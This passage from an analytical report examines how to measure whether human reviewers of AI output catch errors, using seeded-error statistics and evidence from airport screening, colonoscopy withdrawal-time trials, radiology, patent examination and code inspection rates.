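Airports already test reviewers this way during ordinary work. *Threat image projection* software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots the threat. Screeners get frequent feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

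The precedent also shows how hard it is to make realistic errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the projected threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and after a correction for how the images were sampled, 34% were unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it. The unrealistic share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags.

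Riz à Porta and colleagues expect unrealistic threats to be easier to find, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. If screeners caught every unrealistic threat, their miss rate on the rest would be about 18%, compared with 12% overall.

The researchers still consider the hit rate suitable for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do well in a certification test. That is enough for a manager to decide who needs training, but a risk model needs the actual level of detection, for which the evidence is weaker.

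Such a test also has to keep running. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection results in fiscal year 2013. On some new X-ray machines, the software was incompatible and projection stayed off for an extended period.

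### How many seeded errors are enough

If reviewers catch all 14 of 14 seeded errors, the result supports a detection probability of at least 80% at 95% confidence. The reason is that reviewers who catch only 80% would get 14 in a row with a probability of 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. To support 95%, they must catch 59 of 59. In general, for a perfect score to support a detection probability of d, the test needs

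n = ln(0.05) / ln(d)

seeded errors, rounded up. A test that permits one miss has to be larger, and the tester must choose the size in advance.

| Detection to be supported | Seeded errors, no misses | Seeded errors, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Small tests often fail good reviewers. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 14 out of 14. To have an 80% chance of showing that this reviewer catches more than 80% of errors, the tester needs about 82 seeded errors and can allow ten misses.

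These figures don't account for some errors being harder to find than others. In the coding study, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a pooled result depends heavily on which errors the tester chose. Each error type needs its own test if the risk model treats types separately, and each time band does too if the model also uses time.

Suppose there are five types of error, four time bands and four reviewers.

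| Tested separately | Number of tests | Seeded errors for 80% | Seeded errors for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 14 | 59 |
| Each error type | 5 | 70 | 295 |
| Each type in each time band | 20 | 280 | 1,180 |
| The same for each reviewer | 80 | 1,120 | 4,720 |

If seeded errors make up 2% of the queue, a team must review 14,000 items to see 280 of them. The team in the earlier example reviews 120 items a day, so it would need 117 working days. To see 1,180 seeded errors, it would need almost two years, and the organisation might well have replaced the AI system by then.

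Even these figures are too low if the organisation wants 95% confidence in all 20 results at once. If the true detection rate were exactly 80% in every test, about one test in 20 would pass by luck. A simple correction raises the required number of seeded errors per test from 14 to 27.

To save effort, it is better to drop the time bands and test only the error types that matter most than to run a separate exam. Crediting measured detection makes this possible, since the credit no longer depends on a curve. A separate exam would be much quicker, because half of the items could be faulty, but reviewers would know they were being tested and would expect to find errors.

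### When seeded errors mislead

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than the AI system's own. A tester might alter a figure so that it no longer adds up, while the system tends to produce figures that are consistent and wrong. Ghanem proposes a ratio that measures this problem:

ρ = miss rate on the system's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors

If reviewers miss 20% of the seeded errors and ρ is 2, they miss 40% of the real ones, and the credit should be 0.60 instead of 0.80. To estimate ρ, the organisation needs a set of real errors, which it could get by having experts recheck a random sample of the AI system's output in depth. Rechecking is expensive, but the errors it finds can be used as seeds in later tests. Litvak, who had no such set, notes that nobody knows how the seeded errors compare with those in real papers.

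A company can also track errors that surface after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording what kind of human review each output had, which defects people found later, how severe the defects were and how long they took to surface. These records will miss any defect that nobody notices, so they can show that a credit is too high but not that it is right.

Reviewers may also recognise the test. Besides projecting images, the TSA has people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In fiscal year 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. GAO reports that screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Several airports struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise, and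 some borrowed local government employees or new recruits. The gap shrank after the TSA discussed the findings with the airports.

Suspicion alone can change how people review. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the second. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly afterward. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

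The extra care may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds, an annual test would measure reviewers at their most alert and overstate their detection for the rest of the year. A small, steady supply of seeded errors avoids this, because reviewers then work under the same conditions every day. Ghanem also advises organisations to protect and rotate the test items.

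Rare, severe errors are also hard to test for because the tester has few real examples to copy and may not think of the error that eventually does the damage. The tester can still seed such errors as often as necessary, just as airports project images of bombs onto X-ray scans because screeners almost never see a real one. But severe errors tend to need high detection, and supporting a claim of 99% detection takes 299 catches without a miss. For an error that could kill someone, an organisation may have to rely on another safeguard because it cannot collect enough evidence about its reviewers.

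### Time as a check between tests

A test shows reviewers' ability only at the time they took it. *Airport Passenger Screening* reports that in 2003 the TSA treated its covert tests as a "snapshot" of a screener's ability, not as a measure of screener performance. A risk model also has to credit reviews done in the weeks after a test, when reviewers may be tired or have twice as many items to review.

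Seeded errors reveal changes in detection slowly. In the team of four, each person reviews 30 items a day and meets about three seeded errors a week. If one reviewer's detection fell from 80% to 40%, reliably noticing the drop would take about ten seeded errors, or more than three weeks. Review times are available for all 30 items every day, with almost no effort.

The organisation could record how long each reviewer takes during the test and compare later reviews with that. Suppose a reviewer earned a credit of 0.80 while spending 50 to 110 seconds on most items. If the reviewer's times later drop to 20 seconds, the risk model suspends the credit until the reviewer passes another test. A fast expert keeps the credit because reviewers are compared with their own pace rather than a team-wide minimum.

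A sudden drop in review time is a good reason to doubt the credit, but a normal review time doesn't confirm it. If the AI system starts making a new kind of error, reviewers may spend as long as ever and still miss most of those errors. A change to the system should therefore trigger a new test, even if review times stay the same.

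## Whether requiring more time makes reviewers catch more

A detection curve can predict the effect of a minimum review time only if the extra time itself makes reviewers catch more. Suppose the careful half of a team spends two minutes on each item and catches 80% of errors, while the careless half spends 30 seconds and catches 30%. If there are 20 errors, ten for each half, nine escape. The organisation then requires everyone to spend two minutes on each item. If the careless reviewers were missing errors for lack of time, they will now catch 80% too, and only four errors will escape. If they were missing errors because they weren't really looking, they may sit through the extra 90 seconds and still catch 30%, so nine will still escape. The team's records from before the requirement look the same in both cases.

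The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors set a minimum inspection time, tested it and later raised it. The doctor pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The *withdrawal time* is how long the doctor takes to pull the camera out, including the inspection. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

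### From six minutes to eight

The first American advice, to spend 6 to 10 minutes withdrawing the colonoscope, rested on little evidence. In a study where patients had two colonoscopies in a row, the two doctors who missed the fewest adenomas averaged eight minutes or more on withdrawal when the bowel was normal. The medical news site MDedge describes another comparison, of two doctors already known to differ in how many adenomas they missed. The one who missed fewer averaged 8 minutes 55 seconds, and the other 6 minutes 41 seconds. But experts who watched recordings of both also scored the slower doctor higher for technique, so either time or technique could explain the difference.

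The six-minute standard followed a study by Barclay, Vicari and colleagues (2006), *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*. They recorded the work of 12 experienced gastroenterologists in one practice, including 2,053 first-time screening examinations. When the doctors removed no polyps, withdrawing the scope took between 3.1 and 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes found growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for faster doctors. Barclay and colleagues took the six-minute cutoff from expert opinion, so their result doesn't show that six is a better minimum than five or seven. They called the study preliminary, but a task force of two American medical societies adopted six minutes as a quality indicator the same year.

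The same societies raised the figure to eight minutes in 2024, according to *ASGE/ACG Quality Task Force Updates Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Rex, 2024), a summary by the update's lead author. By then, randomised trials had shown that longer withdrawal increases detection. In *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*, Schoenfeld (2024) cites these trials as part of the reason for the change.

The standard applies to a doctor's average over normal examinations, where the doctor takes no samples and removes nothing. It sets no minimum for each patient. Bowels differ in length, and a doctor can carefully inspect a short, clean one in less than six minutes. Earlier versions of the American guidelines warned against applying the standard to an individual case, but lawyers have reportedly done so after a missed cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) also tells clinics to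 measure each doctor's withdrawal time, which should average at least six minutes and ideally nine.

Time is also a secondary measure in colonoscopy. Rex's four priority indicators include the adenoma detection rate, with a minimum target of 35%, but not withdrawal time. Schoenfeld describes withdrawal time as a process measure, which stands in for an outcome that is harder to record. Colonoscopy is therefore a precedent for using time to supplement measured detection, but it offers much less support for a rule that credits each item on time alone.

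### Doctors who choose their own pace

Comparisons between slow and fast doctors are hard to trust, both because the doctors may differ in carefulness and because finding something takes time. A doctor who sees an adenoma has to remove it, which lengthens the examination. *Withdrawal time in colonoscopy, past, present, and future, a narrative review* mentions a trial in which software that highlights polyps raised detection and also lengthened withdrawal from 7.8 to 8.3 minutes, though nobody had designed the software to slow doctors down.

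Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026) show how much the second problem matters in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*. They analysed 31,780 colonoscopies from seven Israeli clinics. Doctors found adenomas in 9.3% of examinations with a recorded withdrawal time under six minutes and in 37.6% of those over ten minutes. The recorded time includes removing growths and taking samples, so part of this fourfold difference arises because finding adenomas makes the withdrawal take longer.

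To get around this, Khader and colleagues measured each doctor's pace only on examinations where the doctor found no polyps and took no samples. They compared that pace with the doctor's detection rate over all patients. Among 107 doctors, the slowest quarter found adenomas in 23.6% of patients and the fastest quarter in 14.6%. This gap is still substantial, but far smaller than in the raw records.

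The two methods also give very different estimates of how much an extra minute improves detection. In the model based on recorded time, the detection rate rises by more than half, from 13.6% at six minutes to 21.0% at eight. In the model based on each doctor's pace in normal examinations, it rises by about a fifth, from 18.5% at five minutes to 22.3% at eight.

An organisation that fits a detection curve to its review logs would make the same mistake, because reviewers who find an error in an AI system's output need time to describe or correct it. It could use the same remedy and measure each reviewer's pace only on items they approved unchanged.

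This correction doesn't account for how careful each doctor is. Slow doctors may also be more likely to look behind folds and wash away debris. Pace accounted for only 19% of the variance in detection between doctors, and among the 44 who averaged six to eight minutes, detection ranged from 10.2% to 41.3%. Khader and colleagues also compared examinations by the same doctor, which removes lasting differences in skill and care, and the association became slightly stronger. But for that comparison they had to use the recorded time, which again includes the time spent removing what the doctor found.

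Data from Minnesota link withdrawal time to a more important outcome, interval cancers, which appear after a screening examination and before the next one is due. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 76,810 screening colonoscopies by 51 gastroenterologists, whose withdrawals averaged 8.3 minutes. Patients of slower doctors had fewer interval cancers, and *Withdrawal time in colonoscopy* reports that these were fewest among patients whose doctors averaged more than eight minutes. Most interval cancers come from growths that a doctor missed, so their number roughly measures missed growths. But the doctors had chosen their own pace, and the slower ones may have been thorough in other ways that helped their patients.

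### Trials that assign the time

Randomised trials can separate the effect of time from the effect of a careful doctor. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate*, randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a six-minute or nine-minute withdrawal, and the doctors used a timer to adjust their speed. Random assignment should have kept careful doctors from being concentrated in one group.

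The researchers acknowledged in Veeva's *9 minutes for tandem colonoscopy withdrawal*, a registry entry for their next trial, that their first trial had included patients having colonoscopies for different reasons and could not measure how many adenomas doctors missed. They therefore gave 733 people at 11 centres two inspections in a row, one lasting nine minutes and the other six. Half had the nine-minute inspection first, and the other half had the six-minute one first. The *miss rate* is the share of all the adenomas found that doctors found only in the second inspection.

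An earlier trial by four expert doctors used a similar design to compare three-minute and six-minute first inspections, each followed by a second inspection of six minutes.

| Trial | Patients | Times compared | Patients with an adenoma found | Miss rate of the first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,027 | 6 and 9 minutes | 27.1% and 36.6% | Not measured |
| Follow-up with two inspections | 733 | 6 and 9 minutes | 33.5% and 42.3% | 36.6% and 14.5% |
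| Four experts | 200 | 3 and 6 minutes | 39.2% and 40.6% | 48.0% and 22.9% |

Together, these results are good evidence that requiring more time can increase detection. *9-Minute Withdrawal Time Improves Adenoma Detection Rate Compared With 6-Minute Withdrawal Time* (Aziz, Haghbin and colleagues, 2023) pooled three trials with 2,159 patients. The nine-minute withdrawal raised the adenoma detection rate by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 40%). This is close to the increase of about a fifth that Khader and colleagues estimated from doctors' pace in normal examinations. If carefulness explained most of the difference between slow and fast doctors, assigning withdrawal times should have produced a much smaller effect. However, the two estimates cover different doctors and slightly different times, so their agreement may be partly luck.

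The last row of the table also shows how a poor measure can hide the benefit of time. The experts found at least one adenoma in almost the same share of patients at three and six minutes, but they found 0.55 adenomas per patient at three minutes and 0.80 at six. The detection rate counts a patient once, whether the doctor finds one of three adenomas or all three. A test of AI review would have the same problem if faulty items often contained several errors and the test recorded only whether reviewers rejected each item.

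### From miss rates to detection probabilities

A risk model needs the detection probability, and the miss rate is not quite one minus that figure. It leaves out the adenomas that both inspections missed, and it depends on how thorough the second inspection was. If every adenoma is equally easy to find and the two inspections are independent, then

miss rate = b × (1 − a) / (a + b − a × b)

where a is the detection probability of the first inspection and b that of the second. In the follow-up trial, one group gives this equation with six minutes first and the other gives it with nine minutes first. Solving the two together puts the detection probability at about 57% for six minutes and 77% for nine. The extra three minutes would then have nearly halved the share of adenomas that escaped, from 43% to 23%.

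The same calculation for the four experts gives about 43% at three minutes and 70% at six. These estimates are probably too high in both trials, because an adenoma hidden behind a fold in the first inspection is likely to be hard to see in the second too. They still suggest that detection rises steeply between three and nine minutes, and the inspection time was assigned for each estimate.

It is less clear whether extra time catches the errors that matter most. *Evaluation of polyp detection in relation to procedure time*, an observational study of 10,159 colonoscopies, reported a correlation of 0.64 between doctors' procedure times and how often they found polyps of any size. The correlation fell to 0.42 for polyps over 10 millimetres and 0.20 for those over 20 millimetres. Large polyps may be easy to spot even in a fast procedure, but they are also rare, and correlations based on rare findings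 tend to be weak.

In the follow-up trial, by contrast, the miss rate for advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, was 46.9% when the six-minute inspection came first and 5.3% when the nine-minute one did. Advanced adenomas are uncommon, so these percentages probably come from few cases, and the true difference could be much smaller. The trial is still the better evidence because it assigned the inspection times, and it suggests that a longer inspection can catch serious errors as well as trivial ones.

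### Who gains, and when the gains level off

Less experienced doctors gained the most in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Their detection rate rose from 23.5% to 36.8%. Khader and colleagues cite similar results from Taghiakbari and colleagues, who used video recordings to subtract the time spent removing growths. An extra minute was associated with a detection rate 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points higher among high-performing doctors and 1.2 to 3.4 points higher among low performers. The low performers would have needed about 11 minutes to reach a detection rate of 26%.

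Estimates of where extra time stops helping vary widely. In Khader and colleagues' analysis of recorded time, the gain from another minute is largest at 7.8 minutes, where it is 3.9 percentage points, and falls to 2.1 points at 12 minutes and 1.2 at 15. Time spent removing growths distorts these figures, and in the comparison of doctors' usual pace the curve begins to flatten at around seven minutes. Khader and colleagues also cite an analysis by Desai and colleagues in which detection kept rising until about 13 minutes, even after excluding time spent on removal and cleaning.

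None of these is a firm basis for a maximum, since all three depend on how long doctors happened to take. The trials assigned three, six or nine minutes, so they can't show what happens after nine. An organisation that wants to know when longer reviews stop being worthwhile therefore has to assign some reviews that it expects to be too long.

### When a hospital requires the time

*Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney and colleagues, 2008) reports a less encouraging result from a hospital that asked all 42 of its endoscopists to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal. Across 23,910 colonoscopies, compliance in examinations without treatment rose from 65% to almost 100%. The number of polyps found per colonoscopy, initially 0.48, did not increase significantly overall or in any size group.

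NEJM Clinician's summary of the study suggests that long withdrawal times may only be a marker of thorough examinations. If so, the hospital lengthened withdrawal times without making examinations more thorough. Gastroenterologists have also worried that some colleagues "play to the clock", slowing down to reach the target while still inspecting the bowel badly. This is the same behaviour as settling just above a cutoff.

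The policy may also have changed examination times too little to have a detectable effect. About two thirds of the examinations already met the target. If the other third each became two minutes longer, the average would rise by 0.7 minutes. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, three extra minutes raised the mean number of polyps per patient from 0.9 to 1.1, or roughly 7% per minute. At that rate, the hospital's figure would have risen from 0.48 to about 0.50. Changes in the mix of patients over the study period could easily hide an increase that small, and the study had no comparison group.

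The result is therefore weak evidence that extra inspection time doesn't work, but it clearly shows a problem with measuring compliance. A risk model that counted only examinations that met the minimum time would have credited 65% of them at the start and nearly all of them at the end. The reported benefit would have grown by about half, with no measured improvement in detection.

Barclay's practice had more success with a different rule. According to NEJM Clinician, it set a target of eight minutes for screening examinations, with two minutes for each segment of the bowel. A timer sounded at two, four, six and eight minutes. *Withdrawal time in colonoscopy* gives detection rates of 34.7% with the timer and 23.5% without it. The lower figure matches the practice's overall rate in the 2006 study, so the comparison appears to be with the practice's own earlier results. *Targeting Withdrawal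 Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tseng and Chou, 2009) also reports an improvement, for a single endoscopist who adopted a six-minute target.

Such before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the effect of the extra time. Barclay's colleagues had just learned that their detection rates differed more than threefold, which may have made them more careful with or without the timer. The timer also signaled every two minutes, which gave doctors a reason to spread their time over the whole bowel. A doctor given only a seven-minute total can linger wherever inspection is easiest.

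Trials of AI assistance also suggest that how doctors use the time matters. In a trial by Su and colleagues, described in the same review, software alerted doctors when they were withdrawing the camera too fast and when the bowel needed cleaning. Average withdrawal time rose from 5.68 to 7.03 minutes, and adenoma detection rose from 16.5% to 28.9%. That is a 75% increase in detection for less than a minute and a half of extra time, compared with 23% for three extra minutes in the pooled trials. Time alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference. In a trial of 704 patients, a system called ENDOANGEL, which also pointed out areas the doctor hadn't inspected, more than doubled the odds of finding an adenoma.

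### When an employer takes time away

Evidence from patent offices concerns the opposite change, where the employer shortens the review. Frakes and Wasserman, whom Naito cites, found that examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions cut their hours per application.

Here the office, not the examiner, changes the review time, so the result can't be explained simply by careful people working slowly and careless people working fast. Promoted examiners also have more experience, which should make their reviews better. But a promotion may bring other changes, such as less supervision or new duties, that could also make an examiner more lenient.

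The patent evidence is a good reason to expect harm when a manager halves the time for reviewing AI output, but a weaker reason to expect an equal benefit when the manager doubles it. An examiner with fewer hours has to leave something out, whereas a reviewer with a longer minimum may spend the extra time checking more or just waiting. The colonoscopy trials show that trained people who know what to inspect can use added minutes well, but the hospital policy shows that longer recorded times don't guarantee they will.

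### Imposing a delay on people who review AI output

A locked "approve" button is a weaker intervention than a timed colonoscopy because a reviewer who must wait 60 seconds can read email in another window. A doctor who must take nine minutes to withdraw the camera is still holding it and watching the screen. An organisation could reduce this difference by copying the two-minute segments, for example by asking the reviewer to open each source document and mark each section as checked before the button unlocks. People can also tick boxes without reading, so the organisation would still have to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

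Until it has done so, a cautious risk model should give reviewers no higher a detection probability than they had before the rule lengthened their reviews. In the example at the start of this section, the careless half of the team would keep its detection probability of 0.30 even after its reviews grew from 30 seconds to two minutes. Raising it to the careful half's 0.80 would assume that review time explained the whole difference between the two halves.

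To measure how requiring more time affects detection, the organisation could randomly assign each item a short or long minimum, so that every reviewer works under both, and compare the share of seeded errors caught under each. Suppose reviewers catch 50% with the short minimum and 65% with the long one, with no false alarms to subtract. The organisation would need about 170 seeded errors under each minimum to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The four-person team from earlier, which sees 2.4 seeded errors a day, would need about 142 working days to see all 340.

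The comparison should count every item in the group it was randomly assigned to, including items on which reviewers spent much longer than the short minimum. If the analyst groups items by how long reviewers actually spent, careful reviewers and difficult items will again be concentrated in the slow group, which defeats the purpose of random assignment.

Even in a good trial, reviewers know they are being studied. They may use the added time well for a few weeks and later learn to sit idle until it has passed. The organisation should therefore keep the short minimum for a small random share of low-risk items after it adopts the longer one. If the difference in detection between the two groups shrinks towards zero, the risk model should stop giving credit for the extra time, even if every logged review still meets the minimum.

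## Whether a curve measured on one task holds for another

In the colonoscopy trials, withdrawing for nine minutes instead of six raised detection by 23%. Radiologists look for the same polyps on CT scans, but extra time seems to help them much less. *Computed tomographic colonography* reports that they took an average of 30.5 minutes to read a scan they judged normal, and that each 16% increase in this time was associated with a 1% increase in detection. At that rate, a 50% increase in time, as in the colonoscopy trials, would be associated with an increase in detection of about 3%. The radiologists chose their own pace, so their results can't be fairly compared with those of a randomised trial. Still, a hospital could not safely apply a time rule from one procedure to the other.

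The same problem arises when an organisation measures a detection curve on one kind of AI output and uses it for another. On the illustrative curve, a 98-second review catches 80% of errors. If the errors in a new kind of summary take twice as long to find, the same review catches 60%. It then misses 40% of errors, twice the rate used in the risk model.

### Hard items take longer and go wrong more often

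Review logs can make extra time look harmful, because reviewers spend longer on hard items and still miss more of the errors in them. Suppose these are the true detection rates:

| | 60-second review | 120-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 85% | 95% |
| Hard items | 30% | 50% |

Reviewers who set their own pace might spend 60 seconds on easy items and 120 on hard ones. The logs would then show 85% detection in the short reviews and 50% in the long ones. An analyst who ignored difficulty would conclude that reviewers should hurry, although more time improves detection on both kinds of item.

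Researchers at an academic medical centre found that radiologists had spent longer on the brain and spine scans they misread than on those they read correctly. The 564 misread scans took an average of 16.3 minutes, compared with 14.8 minutes for the 1,019 read correctly. The researchers matched the scans by radiologist and type of examination, but two scans of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty.

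An experiment that controlled reading speed found the opposite. Five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. They had 6 major misses in 60 reports at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* cites Muroff and Berlin's caution against applying such small studies to all radiologists. Five people are too few to establish how fast anyone should read, but the researchers sorted the scans by difficulty and assigned them at random, so harder scans are unlikely to explain the extra misses.

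An organisation can do the same with AI output by sorting items into types and randomly assigning each item within a type a time limit of, say, 30, 60 or 120 seconds.

*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports both patterns in one experiment. People solved increasingly difficult visual puzzles with 10 minutes, 20 minutes or no time limit for the whole test. As the puzzles got harder, people took longer over each one and got fewer right. But tighter time limits lowered accuracy by about the same amount on every puzzle.

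Other tasks show a similar split. In *Speed accuracy tradeoff?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2020) analysed 29 datasets from cognitive tasks in which people varied their own pace. Spending slightly longer often did not predict a more accurate answer, whereas time limits consistently lowered accuracy. Among very quick answers, however, the slower ones were usually more accurate. Logs may therefore provide a first estimate of the time below which reviews become careless, but not of how long a review needs to take.

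### Two questions about the same text

The right minimum also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to read short news texts and judge whether a machine had written them and whether the news was fake. Half of the 2,438 judgements took 34 seconds or less.

| Time taken | Correct about who wrote it | Correct about whether it was fake |
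|---|---|---|
| 34 seconds or less | 47.8% | 67.3% |
| More than 34 seconds | 56.4% | 74.1% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the quick readers did about as well as guessing on who had written the text, but much better on whether it was true. An organisation that had tested its reviewers only on whether news was true might count a 30-second review that was useless for detecting AI text.

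Loth and colleagues call the differences between fast and slow judgements descriptive. Each participant made several judgements, which the analysis did not account for. Participants also chose their own pace, and 34 seconds is the median, so it doesn't mark the point where detection begins.

Within the same task, results varied with the material. Participants recognised 58.6% of fake AI-written texts as AI-written, but only 44.6% of true ones. They also got worse at spotting fake news as they went on, from 71.2% accuracy on their first ten texts to 60.9% on texts 21 to 30, while their accuracy about authorship stayed at around 56%. Some of the decline may be due to participants dropping out, but a ten-item test could still overstate how well reviewers do later in a shift. Loth and colleagues call their figures a snapshot because they depend on the AI models that wrote the texts, which included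 GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) found a curve that levelled off much earlier. Judges compared two opinion pieces and chose the one they thought a human had written. Both writers had access to an AI chatbot, but Tabach had warned one of them that a detector would scan the text. In the fastest quarter of responses, which took less than 10.6 seconds, judges picked the warned writer 48% of the time, close to chance. In the three slower quarters, they picked that writer 55% to 57% of the time, with no clear gain from further reading.

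The survey made judges wait ten seconds before they could choose. If the recorded times include that wait, the fastest quarter chose within about 0.6 seconds of the buttons unlocking, and their choices were no better than guesses. This would be expected if they sat through the delay without reading. The evidence is only suggestive, since neither answer was strictly correct and the judges again set their own pace.

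### When a new tool shortens the review

A minimum review time can become too long once reviewers have a better tool. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. Before the court rules for the creditor, its staff must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The study tested an AI assistant, built for the project, that gives a recommendation on each requirement and cites the passages that support it. In the test, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without.

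The assistant cut the average time per requirement by 12.8 seconds, or about 26%, from roughly 49 seconds to 37. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from 88% to 94%. If the court had already set a minimum of 45 seconds per requirement, a typical review with the assistant would have earned no credit, even though it was more accurate than one without.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, however. The precision and recall that Worledge and colleagues report for each requirement imply roughly these totals:

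| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| D, detection adjusted for guessing | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The eight extra catches could be due to chance, and six of them involved a single requirement. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers with the assistant can work a quarter faster without catching noticeably fewer defects, but weak evidence that they catch more.

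The time saved ranged from 7% to 34%, depending on the requirement. It was largest where the reviewer would otherwise have searched many pages, and smallest for confirming that the complaint included a contract or credit statement. Cutting every minimum by 26% would leave some too long and others too short.

The students' performance also doesn't show how well the court's own staff would do. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The staff average four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds per requirement. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. Unaided students rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects. The staff have more experience, but their shorter reviews and lack of a checklist may have outweighed it.

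### Lines of code per hour

Software engineers have long measured inspection speed in lines of code per hour. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives results from two studies:

| Study | Lines inspected per hour | Share of lines in which inspectors found errors |
|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6% |
| | 150 | 1.2% |
| | 200 | 0.6% |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7% |
| | 450 | 1.5% |
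| | 750 | 0.8% |

Inspectors found fewer errors at higher speeds in both studies. But at 150 lines per hour, Russell's inspectors found three times as many errors as Basili and Perricone's. Russell's inspectors may have been more skilled, or the code they inspected may have contained more errors. Neither study's figures give a detection probability, because that requires knowing how many errors the inspectors missed.

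Russell's figures also work out to about six errors found per hour at every speed. One explanation is that inspectors found as many errors in each extra minute as in the one before, in which case detection had not levelled off even at 150 lines per hour. Another is that errors slowed the inspectors down, just as removing polyps lengthens a colonoscopy. If each error took about ten minutes to handle, the figures would look the same even if speed had no effect on detection.

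Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, addressed part of this problem by controlling for developer ability and other factors, and found that review speed still mattered. Developers who reviewed their own code at 200 lines per hour or less found more than half of its defects.

*Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) describes inspectors who covered 630 lines per hour and still found a reasonable number of defects. That speed is hard to apply elsewhere because the count included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed the inspectors to certain parts of the code. In an organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers found 14% of defects when they checked their own work at over 700 lines per hour, while colleagues found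 68% at just over 200. These two results come from different people doing different kinds of review, so they are not two points on one curve.

AI-written code may need its own curve. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no difference in rounds at one software company after controlling for the author, the month and the size of the change. AI-written changes still took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, but that includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent on them.

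### Why reverted changes say little about missed errors

The company that He and colleagues studied had set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. In ten months, code changes per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

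The revert rate could hold steady after review becomes lighter even if reviewers catch only half the share of errors they used to, because the code may have improved at the same time. If 10% of changes contain an error and reviewers catch 40% of those errors, 6% of changes go out with an error. If the code improves until only 7.5% of changes contain an error, reviewers can catch just 20% of them and 6% of changes will still go out with one. A manager who sees the steady revert rate might therefore wrongly conclude that lighter review was just as good.

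Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best way to fix it. He et al. warn that revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They also looked at bug fixes made soon after a merge and found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but a security flaw might go unnoticed for years.

Their figures also show how a fixed minimum can become outdated. The median change grew from 35 lines in early 2025 to 61 a year later. At 200 lines per hour, the time needed to review it would have risen from 10.5 minutes to about 18, so a 10-minute minimum per change would have been almost right at first and far too short by the end.

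Reviewers' habits may also change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked tens of thousands of merged code changes per quarter and found that people wrote fewer comments per thousand lines as AI use grew. The drop occurred in changes with and without signs of AI use. This suggests that reviewers were paying less attention, though better code would also get fewer comments.

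### Rare errors

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner and become less willing to call something an error. The time log would record only the shorter search.

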